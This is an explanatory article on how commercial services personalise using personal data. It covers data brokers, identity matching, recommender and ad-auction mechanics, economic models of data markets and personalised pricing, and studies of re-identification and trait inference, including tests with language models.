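# Personalisation from user data: evidence on privacy, consent and fairness in commercial services

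## How personal data is turned into predictions and revenue

Personalisation means using data about a person to change what they see, which offers reach them or what price they pay. Shops, social networks, search engines and streaming services do this mostly with machine learning, which fits a statistical model to records of past behaviour and uses it to predict what someone will do next. These records are personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Personal data also includes inferred data, which is information that people never stated but a model predicted about them. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's traits, interests or behaviour.

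Much of the revenue comes from behavioural advertising, in which companies use a record of a person's past activity, often across several sites or apps, to choose which ads to show them. Online advertising in the United States alone brought in $225 billion in 2023, according to industry figures cited in *'Cookie-less' identification for/against privacy?* (Sivan-Sevilla, Parham and McGuigan, 2025). In return for their data, people get benefits such as free services and help finding products they like. The dispute is over what they lose. The shopper in the following pages is invented, but companies, researchers or regulators have described each system she encounters.

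### Collection and linking

The shopper looks at trail running shoes on a retailer's website and buys a pair two days later in the retailer's app. The retailer now holds her email address, her delivery address, the purchase and a log of the pages she viewed. Other companies may also have recorded some of her activity, because many websites carry code from outside firms. That code can place a third-party cookie, a small file with an identifying number, in her browser. If the same firm's code runs on the shoe shop and on a news site, the firm can use the number to link her two visits. Tracking firms also exchange their numbers, a practice called cookie syncing. Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2019 measurement in which the average user met one such exchange for every 68 page requests.

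Companies get some of their information about a consumer from data brokers. *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, defines these as businesses that gather and sell personal information that the consumer did not give them directly. CalPrivacy counted over 600 active brokers in July 2026. According to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*, brokers' files can include browsing, spending, health and location data, records of family and friends, and inferences about income, religion or politics.

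The most detailed official study of data brokers began in 2012, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered nine of them to explain their business. *Data Brokers* (FTC, 2014) found that one company held information on more than 1.4 billion transactions, and that seven of the nine had shared data with another broker in the study. A fact about the shopper can therefore pass through several firms she has never heard of, which makes it hard for her to trace an error to its source.

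For this data to be useful, companies have to recognise that a shopper's laptop browser, the app on her phone and the name on her parcel belong to one person. Apple and Mozilla have restricted third-party cookies in their browsers, and the advertising industry has moved towards identifiers derived from email addresses and phone numbers. A retailer might upload its customer list to LiveRamp, which specialises in this matching. LiveRamp links the shopper's email address to its own code, the RampID, and translates the code into identifiers that advertising platforms recognise, such as her phone's device number. Google's Customer Match compares an uploaded list with the accounts of people logged in to Google, so the retailer can reach her on YouTube or in search results.

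Companies often hash email addresses before sharing them. A hash function turns an address into a string of characters that looks random, but the same address always produces the same string. Two companies can therefore compare strings to find their common customers without exchanging readable addresses. Hashing hides the address from a casual observer but, as FTC staff pointed out in July 2024, it does not make the customer anonymous, because the string still singles them out wherever it appears.

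Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues studied the documentation and code of three of these newer systems and concluded that they can follow people for longer than cookies could, because most people rarely change their email address. They also found improvements, in that fewer companies can do the tracking and the systems offer ways to opt out. Such documentation is good evidence of what a system permits but weaker evidence of how companies use it.

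Linking also often goes wrong. MediaPost's *The Match Game* describes a study by Truthset and an industry measurement body of 3.9 billion hashed email records. Links between email and postal addresses were right 51% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 32% to 69% depending on the provider. Truthset sells data validation, so it has an interest in finding errors, but if the figure is even roughly right, many profiles combine details of different people.

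### Training and prediction

A recommender system, which ranks items for each user by predicted interest, shows the principle in its simplest form. Imagine a large table with a row for every customer, a column for every product and a rating wherever a customer has given one. Almost all the cells are empty, and the task is to fill them in. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out the method that became standard after a public contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations. Matrix factorisation gives each user *u* a short list of numbers, the vector *p*ᵤ, and each item *i* a list of the same length, *q*ᵢ. Predicted interest is the product of the two:

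predicted interest = *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ

Suppose the lists have two entries and the shopper's vector is (2, −1). A trail shoe with the vector (1.5, 0.5) scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. A leather dress shoe at (−0.5, 1) scores −2, so the trail shoe goes to the top of her page. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. The software starts from a guess, compares its predictions with the ratings it has, and adjusts both sets of vectors to make the total squared error small:

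Σ (*r*ᵤᵢ − *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ)² + λ (‖*q*ᵢ‖² + ‖*p*ᵤ‖²)

Here *r*ᵤᵢ is a known rating, and the sum runs over all known ratings. The term with λ penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Real systems use more entries, typically 20 to 100, and the entries need not correspond to anything a person could name.

Koren and colleagues note that purchases, browsing and even mouse movements can stand in for ratings, so the shopper does not have to rate anything. The vector for the trail shoe comes mostly from other customers' data, and her two or three clicks are informative only because many strangers clicked in similar patterns before her. Economists call it a data externality when one person's data changes what a company can learn about someone else, including someone who has shared very little.

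Current advertising models apply the same idea with far more inputs. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta uses on Facebook. Its inputs are facts about the user, the advertisement, past interactions between the two, and the context (time, device, place in the app), plus a sequence of the user's past actions, which contained between 500 and 5,000 actions in the experiments. The model estimates how likely the user is to click on the advertisement and how likely they are to "convert", which means to buy or do whatever else the advertiser wants.

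### The decision and the money

A company makes money from a prediction only when it acts on it. It can use the prediction to rank content, as Meta does when it orders the Feed of each of its more than 2 billion Facebook users. It can also use it to set prices. For example, a retailer may withhold a discount from a shopper it expects to buy anyway and offer it to someone else, which is a form of personalised pricing. Most often in this business, the company uses the prediction to choose which advertisement to show.

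The advertiser first names an audience, such as people interested in running. The platform then runs an auction to select who within that audience sees the advertisement, a step called ad delivery. Instagram scores each advertisement using the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that the user will take the desired action, and a rating of the advertisement's quality, according to *How Instagram ads use machine learning*. The advertisement with the highest score wins, even if another advertiser bid more. Search engines once ranked advertisements by bid alone. Google then began to multiply the bid by the estimated likelihood of a click, and much of the rest of the industry followed, according to *Ranking and Tradeoffs in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2013).

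Accurate click predictions are worth money to a platform. In a simple example, advertisers A and B compete for a single slot on the shopper's screen. A bids $2 per click and B bids $0.80, but she would click on A's advertisement only 1% of the time and on B's 4% of the time. The platform ranks them by bid times predicted click rate. It predicts both rates correctly with good data, but predicts 2% for both with poor data.

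| Platform's data | Score of A | Score of B | Winner | What the view is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1% and 4%) | $0.020 | $0.032 | B | $0.80 × 4% = $0.032 |
| Poor (2% for both) | $0.040 | $0.016 | A | $2 × 1% = $0.020 |

Better data adds $0.012 to the value of each view, or $12 per thousand views. The shopper may also benefit, because she is four times as likely to find the advertisement worth clicking.

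This example simplifies the payment rule. In the auctions that *An Adaptive Online Ad Auction Scoring Algorithm for Revenue Maximization* (2012) describes, the winner pays only the minimum needed to keep its position. With good data, B would then pay $0.50 a click, because $0.50 × 4% equals A's score, and the platform would earn $0.020 from the view. With poor data, A would pay $0.80 a click and the platform would earn $0.008. The gap is again $0.012, but only by coincidence. The example also assumes that advertisers do not change their bids in response. The rule changes who gets the money, because B keeps part of the value of the better match.

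The gap is why companies treat personal data as an asset. Xiong and colleagues measure prediction error relative to a simple guess of the average click rate, and they report that at Meta's scale, cutting it by 0.02% is enough to affect revenue measurably. Their new model cut it by 0.25% and raised conversions on Facebook's Feed and Reels by 4.3%, though part of that gain came from the model being larger. *Memento* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, gives clearer evidence of the value of the records themselves. Extending the usable history of each person to more than a year raised clicks by 1% and the conversion rate by 1.2%. These figures compare a strong system with a slightly stronger one, so they do not show what advertising would earn without personal data.

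Companies also pay for the ability to link records. In November 2026 the French advertising group Publicis completed its $2.2 billion purchase of LiveRamp (Meio & Mensagem, *Publicis Groupe conclui aquisição de US$ 2,2 bi da LiveRamp*, 2026). Rival agencies also rely on LiveRamp's identifiers, and an FTC order requires Publicis to keep the service neutral (Rijo, *Publicis acquires LiveRamp, the data hub its agency rivals rely on*, 2026).

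When the shopper clicks on B's advertisement or scrolls past it, the platform records the user, the advertisement and the outcome, and the next version of the model trains on that record. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on only the last 30 days of data can lose more than half of their predictive performance on patterns from six months earlier, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep old records. The platform gets no outcome for advertisements it never showed her, so its picture of her interests partly reflects its own earlier choices.

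### Three kinds of harm, and some legal terms

A privacy harm occurs when a company or individual learns, exposes or uses information about a person in a way that person had good reason not to expect. For example, the FTC alleged in a complaint that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, which could match them to accounts, learn who was seeking help with their mental health and target advertisements accordingly.

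A consent harm occurs when someone has no real chance to agree or refuse, whatever the company then does with the data. In January 2024, the FTC alleged that InMarket had used a mobile device identifier to track people over time and across apps without their informed consent.

Fairness harms occur when some people get worse offers, prices or opportunities than others because of a trait such as race, or a stand-in for it. One of the broker categories in the FTC's 2014 study, "Urban Scramble", contained a high concentration of low-income Latinos and African-Americans. Such categories could lead to some people seeing advertisements for subprime loans while others see ones for credit cards, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Calls for Consumer Disclosure by Data Brokers* (2014). Outside audits are needed to find out whether ad delivery discriminates in practice.

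Problems with privacy, consent and fairness can occur separately. A person may knowingly agree to a profile that a company then uses to charge them more, and a company that collects data without permission may still treat all its customers alike. A remedy for one problem will therefore not necessarily address the others.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. It lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract and the company's "legitimate interests" where the person's own interests do not override them. The retailer can use the shopper's address to deliver her shoes under the contract, without asking for consent. Where a company relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to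 give. Companies have often failed to meet these requirements. Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which only 11.8% of the consent banners tested met minimum requirements, and a 2019 study in which 49% of EU websites placed a cookie before the visitor had agreed.

Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. It restricts secondary use, which is use for a purpose other than the original one. In an example from the FTC's 2014 study, a motorcycle dealer might use the broker category "Biker Enthusiasts" to offer discounts, while an insurer might use it as a sign of risky behaviour. In the United States, the FTC often compares what a company promises customers with what it does. California has gone further by requiring brokers, since 1 August 2026, to collect deletion requests from a state platform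 and erase matching records, with some exemptions.

### Where private information can leak

A personalised service can reveal information through routes that deleting or securing stored data does not address. In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) distinguish four such routes and argue that testing a model on its own will miss some of them.

Data-access leakage happens when a system retrieves or passes on more information than the task needs or the person expects. A shopping assistant might send the user's home address to an outside tool without the address appearing on screen. Inferential leakage happens when the system works out something sensitive that the person never disclosed, such as a major life event from a run of purchases. Behavioural leakage happens when the system's output reveals private information. Someone who glances at a feed full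 of one political movement's posts, for example, learns something about its owner. Compositional leakage happens when pieces of information that are harmless separately become revealing together. A calendar entry, an earlier conversation and a few recommendations may together show that a person is undergoing medical treatment.

The channels overlap by design, and one medical appointment could pass through all four. Salha-Galvan and Xu do not treat every inference as a violation, since services must make inferences to personalise anything. They argue that inference becomes a privacy problem when it goes beyond what the purpose requires or the person would reasonably expect, especially when the company keeps the result, reuses it elsewhere or uses it against the person. They propose a way to classify these risks but do not estimate how common each one is.

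### Kinds of evidence

It is hard to find out how common these harms are because no one outside the company sees the whole pipeline. A shopper sees her own advertisement and price, but not what others saw or which of her records affected what she was shown. Researchers and regulators have used several kinds of evidence, each suited to a particular question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
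|---|---|---|
| Economic models | Under what conditions would data markets or personalised prices help or hurt people? | Whether those conditions hold |
| Laboratory tests | What can someone infer from a record, or trace back to a person? | Whether companies do it |
| Field experiments | What changes, and for whom, when a real service gains or loses data? | Effects on other services and over longer periods |
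| Surveys and choice experiments | Do people understand and accept the use of their data? | How they act when the choice is real |
| Outside audits | Do different people get different advertisements or prices? | Why, since the auditor cannot see inside |
| Company documents, including those on advertising in chatbots | What has a company built, or reserved the right to do? | Whether practice matches the document |
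| Compulsory inquiries | What do companies do out of public view? | How much it affects people |
| Enforcement cases | What did one company do, and did it break the law? | How typical that company is |
| Trials of safeguards | How much protection does a technique give, and at what cost? | Whether companies will adopt it |

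## Economic models of data markets and personalised prices

Economists use models to work out what people and companies would do under stated assumptions, which helps show what is worth measuring. They use models of data markets to study whether companies collect too much or too little personal data, and models of personalised pricing to study who gains when a seller knows more about its customers.

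### Why other people's data lowers the price of yours

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, built a model in which people sell their data cheaply even though they care about privacy a great deal. This happens because of a data externality. A platform that already has records from people who resemble a shopper can guess much of what her own record would reveal. She has little privacy left to protect, so she will accept a low price. In practice, people hand over data for little or nothing, which some economists take as evidence that they do not value privacy much, but the model offers another explanation.

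In the model, each user has a "type", a number the platform wants to know, such as how much she would pay for running shoes. Her data is a noisy reading of that number. Types are correlated across users. The platform offers each user a price for her data, which she can accept or refuse. "Leaked information" about a user is how much all the data the platform holds, hers and other people's, reduces its expected squared error in guessing her type.

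Each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform and costs the user *v*, the value she places on privacy. A user should sell her data if *v* is below 1, because the platform gains more than she loses, but not if *v* is above 1. An ordinary market would produce this result if nobody's data revealed anything about anyone else.

Now take two users whose types each have variance 1 and correlation *r*, and suppose the noise in each reading also has variance 1. With no data, the platform's expected squared error about user 1 is 1. If only user 2 sells, the error falls by *r*²/2. If both sell, it falls by 2/(4 − *r*²). User 1 cannot prevent the first loss, so the platform has to pay her only for the difference:

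price for user 1 = *v* × [2/(4 − *r*²) − *r*²/2]

| Correlation *r* | Leaked about user 1 if only user 2 sells | Leaked if both sell | Extra loss the platform must pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.533 | 0.408 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.627 | 0.222 |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the price falls by more than half, although user 1 loses more privacy in total.

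Suppose both users have a *v* of 1.2, so neither should sell. With no correlation, the platform would have to pay 0.60 for information worth 0.50, so there is no sale. At a correlation of 0.9, it can buy from both for about 0.27 each. Each user then loses 0.75 in privacy and ends up 0.49 worse off than without the market. The platform gains 0.72, less than the users' combined loss of 0.97. Refusing would not help user 1, because user 2's sale alone would also leave her 0.49 worse off. The platform pays less for both users' data (0.53) than it would for one user's alone (0.60).

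Acemoglu and colleagues assume normally distributed types, but their results need only the weaker condition that a person's record reveals less about them when others have already shared theirs. A company could measure the externality by withholding a user's record from its model and checking how well the model still predicts that user's behaviour. The value of privacy is much harder to measure because market prices reflect only the extra loss in the last column of the table. They therefore understate the payment people would want for giving up their privacy if nobody else's data revealed anything about them.

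### When closing the market would help

Low prices alone do not make a data market harmful. If everyone has a *v* below 1, the sales are still worthwhile overall, though the platform keeps more of the gain. The harm comes from people who value their privacy highly and resemble people who do not. Closing the market is certain to raise total welfare, meaning the gains of the platform and all users added together, if

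Σ (*v*ᵢ − 1) × (leaked about *i* by low-value users' data) > Σ (1 − *v*ᵢ) × (leaked about *i* if everyone sells)

where the left-hand sum covers users with *v* above 1 and the right-hand sum covers everyone else. The left side is the least that privacy-conscious users can lose, net of what the platform gains from knowing about them. The right side is the most that the other sales can be worth.

For example, if the correlation stays at 0.9 but user 1 has a *v* of 0.5 and user 2 a *v* of 3, user 1 sells, which creates a net gain of 0.25. User 2 refuses, but the platform still learns 0.405 about her. She loses about 1.22 and the platform gains only 0.41, so the market reduces total value by 0.56.

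In a larger population, much weaker correlations can be enough for the market to do net harm. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two communities of ten people, one with a *v* of 0.9 and the other with a higher value. Correlations within each community are only 0.05. Under their condition, a correlation of 0.1 between the communities is enough for net harm once the second community's *v* reaches about 2.3.

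Competition between platforms does not reliably solve the problem. Malekian, Acemoglu and colleagues (2023), in a talk on the same model, gave two cases in which user 1 cares little about privacy. If user 2 cares a lot, competition can help, because the two join different platforms and user 1's data no longer exposes user 2. If user 2 also cares little, the same split does harm, because neither platform can use one user's data to improve its predictions about the other. In the published model, a rival can also attract users by offering them a service with fewer people like them, which separates users who would be better off together. Competition helps in the first case only if the platforms keep their data separate, which most of the data brokers in the FTC's 2014 study did not do.

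A tax set separately for each person could in theory prevent only the harmful sales, but the tax authority would need to know how much each person values privacy and how everyone's data is correlated. A uniform tax would stop useful sales too. Acemoglu and colleagues instead propose a trusted mediator that would collect everyone's data, including data from people who do not want to sell, and remove the part of each seller's record that predicts other people's data. In the two-user case, the platform would receive user 1's reading minus *r* times user 2's reading, which reveals nothing about user 2. Because users who refused to sell would be fully protected, the platform would have to pay sellers for their whole loss. It would buy data only when the data was worth more than that, so the market could no longer do net harm.

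Acemoglu and colleagues appear to understate how much this protection limits what the platform learns about people who do sell their data. They argue that the platform would still learn just as much about them, but this fails in the two-user example when only user 1 sells. The altered reading reduces the platform's error about her by (1 − *r*²)²/2. At a correlation of 0.9, this is about 0.02, compared with 0.50 without the mediator, because almost anything that describes one of two such similar people also describes the other. The mediator would also hold a great deal of sensitive data, and Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people would trust it.

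Better privacy notices would not help much either, because nobody in the model is misinformed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a remedy has to restrict inference itself, and suggests purpose limitation, collecting less data, or differential privacy, which adds noise to results computed from a dataset. Differential privacy is a doubtful fit because it limits how much any one person's record changes a result, but a platform could still learn about the shopper from patterns in thousands of other people's records.

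### Who gains from personalised prices

Acemoglu and colleagues treat the loss of privacy as a single number and do not examine what the platform does with the information. The platform could use it for price discrimination, which means charging different buyers different prices for the same thing. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out every way that extra information about buyers could affect a monopolist and its customers.

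Suppose four buyers value a product at 10, 10, 4 and 4, and it costs nothing to make. Consumer surplus is the difference between what each buyer was willing to pay and what they paid, added up over everyone who bought.

| What the seller can tell apart | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 for everyone | 20 | 0 |
| One group of {10, 4, 4} and one of {10} | 4 and 10 | 22 | 6 |
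| Every buyer | 10, 10, 4 and 4 | 28 | 0 |

With a single price, the seller charges 10 and earns 20, because a price of 4 would bring in only 16. The two buyers who value the product at 4 don't buy it. In the second row, the seller charges the mixed group 4, because three sales at 4 bring in more than one sale at 10. Everyone now gets the product, and one of the buyers who value it at 10 saves 6. With perfect information, everyone still gets the product, but the seller keeps all the gains.

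Consumers can do better still. Suppose there are twelve buyers, six who value the product at 10 and six who value it at 4. A single price of 10 gives a profit of 60. Now suppose the seller can only distinguish a group of four high-value and six low-value buyers from the other two high-value buyers. It earns 40 from the first group whether it charges them 4 or 10. If it charges them 4 and the other two buyers 10, its total profit stays at 60 and consumers gain 24, which is the entire benefit of serving the low-value buyers.

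These examples favour personalisation because consumers have no surplus under the single price. If the four buyers instead value the product at 10, 4, 4 and 4, the most profitable single price is 4, which gives a profit of 16 and a consumer surplus of 6. A seller that can identify the first buyer charges her 10 and the others 4. Its profit rises to 22, consumer surplus falls to zero, and no additional buyers get the product.

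Bergemann and colleagues proved that, in any such market, every division of the gains within three limits can result from some way of grouping buyers. Consumers cannot end up worse off than if they had bought nothing, the seller cannot earn less than it would with a single price, and the total gains cannot exceed what the product is worth to all the buyers together. Whether a seller's data on its customers helps or harms them therefore depends on which buyers the data lets the seller tell apart.

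A seller that controls the data will prefer the last row of the table. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company that supplies data to sellers might choose groups that favour consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators. But under such groupings, similar people pay different prices. In the second row, one buyer pays 4 and another with the same valuation pays 10. Buyers would also have a reason to hide how much they value the product.

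The result assumes a single seller and consumers who buy whenever the price is no higher than their valuation. Under other assumptions the range of outcomes is narrower. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Arthur Pigou showed in 1920 that splitting a market in two lowers total welfare if demand in both parts is linear and the seller would have served both without the split. With two competing sellers, personalised prices can leave consumers better off than uniform prices, because each seller can cut its price for the other's customers. Researchers can count competitors and can estimate the shape of demand by varying prices at random, as some of the field experiments described later do.

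Other people's data can also change the price a person pays. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, considers a retailer that shares records with an insurer. Suppose each customer values a policy at either 3 or 1. The insurer's best price is 3 if it thinks the chance that a customer has the higher value is more than one in three, and 1 otherwise. If it puts a particular woman's chance at 30%, it quotes her 1. The retailer's record about a similar customer might raise that estimate to 35%, and her quote then rises to 3, although she has never dealt with the retailer. Such a record can also lower someone else's price from 3 to 1. Sun finds that people who already had the low price can only lose and people facing the high price can only gain.

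In Sun's model, the best rule lets each person veto the use of someone else's record in setting her own price. This rule does better than either a ban on sharing or no regulation. It goes much further than the consent European law requires for a person's own data, and to use the veto well, she would need to know whether that record would raise or lower her price. The effect depends on market power and disappears under perfect competition, where sellers cannot raise prices in response to what they learn.

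### The case for using data more widely

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give a reason to expand the use of data, whereas the models so far give reasons to limit it. Data is non-rival, so any number of companies can use the same record at once without using it up. A skin cancer detector trained only on one hospital's images will be worse than one trained on images from every hospital. But a hospital that owns its images may refuse to sell them if it fears helping a competitor.

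Jones and Tonetti compare rules about who owns data. The figures below come from an illustrative example in the 2019 working version of their paper. The "ideal" row shows what a planner weighing privacy against output would choose.

| Rule | Share of data the firm that collected it uses | Share that other firms use | Consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 56% | 56% | 45.3 |
| Consumers own data and may sell it | 49% | 49% | 44.7 |
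| Firms own data and may sell it | 100% | 13% | 40.7 |
| Firms own data and may not sell it | 100% | 0% | 22.4 |

Firms that own data use too much of it themselves and share too little. When consumers own the data, the outcome is close to ideal, because they withhold some for privacy but have no reason to protect one firm from another. A ban on selling data roughly halves consumption. Tonetti told the American Economic Association (2020) that such a ban would protect privacy "in a really costly way".

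Jones and Tonetti do not offer these numbers as forecasts. They set the productivity of data based partly on a guess that data accounts for no more than 5% of the economy. They also assume that sharing all of a person's data with every firm would be as bad for that person as losing 10% of their consumption. They leave price discrimination out of their model and assume that consumers cannot promise to sell their data to only one firm.

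The result also requires one company's data to be useful to another. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Tesla might organise its driving data so differently from Uber's that neither could learn from the other, which would remove the gain from sharing. Researchers can test this by training a model with and without another company's records. Jones and Tonetti cite image recognition studies in which doubling the data cut errors by about 6% on average, but those studies do not measure how much a bookshop's records would improve a shoe shop's recommendations.

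Jones and Tonetti disagree with Acemoglu and colleagues about who bears the loss of privacy when a consumer sells data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the seller bears it, so she weighs it properly against the price. If much of the loss falls on other people, owning the data does not make her take that part into account, and consumers will sell too much.

### Paying people for their data

Some economists want to go beyond ownership and treat data as labour that companies should pay for. Others treat privacy itself as the thing being sold. *Privacy Data Pricing* (2025) describes markets in which people sell a chosen amount of privacy and the price of the data reflects what they lose.

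Paying people for their data would give them a share of the revenue, but it would not by itself correct the externality. Acemoglu and colleagues already assume that platforms pay for data, in money or in services. If the price covered only the extra privacy a person gave up by selling, user 1 in the example with a correlation of 0.9 would be paid for 0.222 of her 0.627 loss. Full compensation would also have to cover what user 2's data revealed about her, even if she sold nothing.

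Payment can also fail because a person's data may benefit other people. In a draft of *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*, Galperti and Perego (2022) found that giving consumers ownership of their data can leave society worse off than letting platforms take it without asking. The group {10, 4, 4} from the pricing example helps show why. If one of the buyers who value the product at 4 withholds her record, the group becomes {10, 4}, and the seller earns more by charging 10 than 4. The high-value buyer loses her saving of 6, and the remaining low-value buyer goes without. A platform that pays only for its own benefit gives the buyer who withheld her record no reason to consider the high-value buyer's loss.

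A second problem Galperti and Perego find is that a platform can use data however it likes after buying it. Full efficiency would require separate contracts for each use, and they doubt that anyone could run so many markets. Purpose limitation in European law addresses a similar problem.

Galperti and Perego, unlike Jones and Tonetti, assume that only one platform can hold a record at a time, and that a platform needs the record to reach the consumer. These assumptions fit marketing lists better than training data. Companies use personal data in both ways, so a payment scheme that works for medical images might work badly for advertising profiles.

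### Equal prices for different groups

Total consumer surplus can rise while one group pays more than another. A law that forbids sellers to use race or gender in setting prices may achieve little, because other data can serve as proxies for them. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, study a stricter rule that requires both groups to face the same distribution of prices among customers who cost the same to serve. A lender could still charge more for a higher risk of default, but could not charge one group more because its members were willing to pay more.

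A seller can comply by pairing each customer in one group with a customer in the other and charging both the same price. Suppose the product costs nothing to make, customers in group L value it at 2 and 6, and those in group H value it at 7 and 10. The seller earns most by pairing 2 with 10 and 6 with 7. It charges the first pair 10, so the customer who values the product at 2 doesn't buy it, and charges the second pair 6. Each group faces one price of 10 and one of 6, and the seller earns 22. It would earn 25 with unrestricted personalised prices and 18 with a single price of 6.

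In this example the rule leaves group H with a surplus of 1 and group L with none, and it prices out a member of L who could have bought under unrestricted personalisation. Strack and Yang show that the pattern is general. The highest-value customers pay their full valuation, some of the lowest-value ones are priced out, and only those in the middle keep a surplus. Either group may gain more overall. A stricter rule, which requires the two groups to buy at the same rates and pay the same prices when they do, helps the group with higher valuations and hurts the other.

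People may be willing to pay more because they are richer or because they have fewer alternatives, and which reason applies depends on the market. Regulators would need to know the reason before they could predict whom a rule on personalised prices would help. They would also need a good measure of cost, since a seller could otherwise attribute a higher price to higher costs.

It is hard to observe how much a customer values a product, because a company usually sees only whether the customer bought it at the price offered. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, therefore propose measures that use only records of prices and purchases, such as the difference between two groups in average price or in the share of people who buy. These measures can conflict. For example, a discount on a vaccine for people who could not otherwise afford it widens the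 gap in prices while narrowing the gap in access, so a regulator has to decide which gap to close.

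## Laboratory tests of what can be inferred about people or traced back to them

Most of the economic models assume that a few records reveal a lot about a person. Laboratory tests measure how much they reveal. Researchers take records for which they know the right answers, hide the answers, and count how many an attacker could recover. Attribute inference means predicting a trait such as age or party preference. Re-identification means linking an unnamed record to the person it describes. Membership inference means working out whether someone's record was in the data used to train a model.

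The best-known test used film ratings that Netflix had published for a contest, with customers' names removed. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of known ratings, such as those in public IMDb reviews, could be enough to find a customer's full record. Their method scores every record by how well it agrees with the known ratings, gives more weight to obscure films than to popular ones, and produces a match only when the best record scores well above the second best. In 2011 Joseph Calandrino and colleagues studied what a system's recommendations reveal about its users, and in 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted private traits from Facebook likes.

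Attacks like these took expertise and a lot of work, which in practice protected most people. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reran the Netflix attack to test whether language models had removed that protection. The researchers drew 1,000 customers from the Netflix data and gave each method a few of one customer's ratings, with about half the star ratings off by one and the dates shifted by up to three weeks. The language models had general instructions in plain English and could run code, but they had no hand-built matching rules.

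| Ratings known | 2008 method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

The 2008 method already succeeds almost every time with eight ratings, so the main change is that an attacker no longer needs to build it. With only two ratings, GPT-5 does much better than the old method and Claude 4.5 does somewhat worse, though Claude's results varied widely between samples. All the figures overstate an attacker's chances in practice, because a real service has far more than 1,000 customers to tell apart.

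### What advertisements reveal about the people who see them

Facebook picks advertisements to suit each user, so someone who can see those advertisements may be able to infer the user's traits. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Ads Become Profiles*, using 435,314 advertisements that 891 Australians saw on Facebook between 2021 and 2023. The participants, volunteers in a research project called the Australian Ad Observatory, installed a browser plugin that copied the advertisements from their feeds. They also filled in a questionnaire about themselves, which provided the correct answers for checking the inferences. A commercial browser extension with permission to read web pages, such as a coupon finder, could read the same advertisements.

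Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, first described each advertisement in words. It then wrote notes on what each browsing session suggested about the viewer. Finally, it used all the notes on a person to guess six of their traits. It had no examples of other users to learn from.

Chen and colleagues compared the guesses with random draws from the Australian population, based on census and election-survey figures. The last column below adds a stricter comparison, calculated from their published questionnaire answers. It shows the score someone would get by ignoring the advertisements and always guessing the most common answer among the volunteers.

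| Trait (possible answers) | Language model | Random draw from population | Commonest answer among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 74.9% | 49.9% | 63.5% |
| Age (7) | 41.2% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Party preference (5) | 39.9% | 19.9% | 37.1% |
| Education (3) | 44.9% | 26.6% | 42.0% |
| Employment (3) | 62.0% | 46.9% | 56.7% |
| Income (12) | 9.1% | 8.3% | 16.5% |

The figures hardly support Chen and colleagues' description of this as inferring traits with "high accuracy". The model gets gender wrong for one person in four and party preference wrong for three in five. Its score for party preference is double that of the random draw, mostly because of the make-up of the sample. Of the volunteers, 73% preferred Labor or the Greens and only 3% preferred the Liberal–National Coalition. Always guessing Labor would do nearly as well as the model. On income, the model is no better than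 the random draw and worse than always guessing the most common answer.

The last column shows how much the advertisements add; an attacker could not use it as a method without knowing the make-up of the sample. The advertisements add most about age. When the model misses the right age bracket, it usually picks one close by, and its average error is 0.85 of a bracket, compared with about 1.6 for always guessing the middle one. The signal about party is weaker. The model's macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to each of the five answers, is 24%, compared with about 11% for always guessing Labor, which never identifies a Greens voter.

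The test also compared the models with people on accuracy and cost. Six people looked at the advertisements from 100 browsing sessions and guessed the same traits. They were right about gender 74% of the time on average, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 76% for the newer GPT-5. The best model was more accurate than they were on education (51% to 34%) and employment (53% to 38%). On party preference they scored 25% and the models between 25% and 32%, a gap too small to mean much with 100 sessions. The people needed about two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour. Gemini 2.0 Flash processed 100 sessions in just over two minutes for 18 cents.

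Newer models did not infer party preference better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which suggests that the advertisements from a single session contain little information about it. The volunteers chose to take part and used a desktop browser, so the results may not apply to people who use Facebook mainly on their phones, or to other countries.

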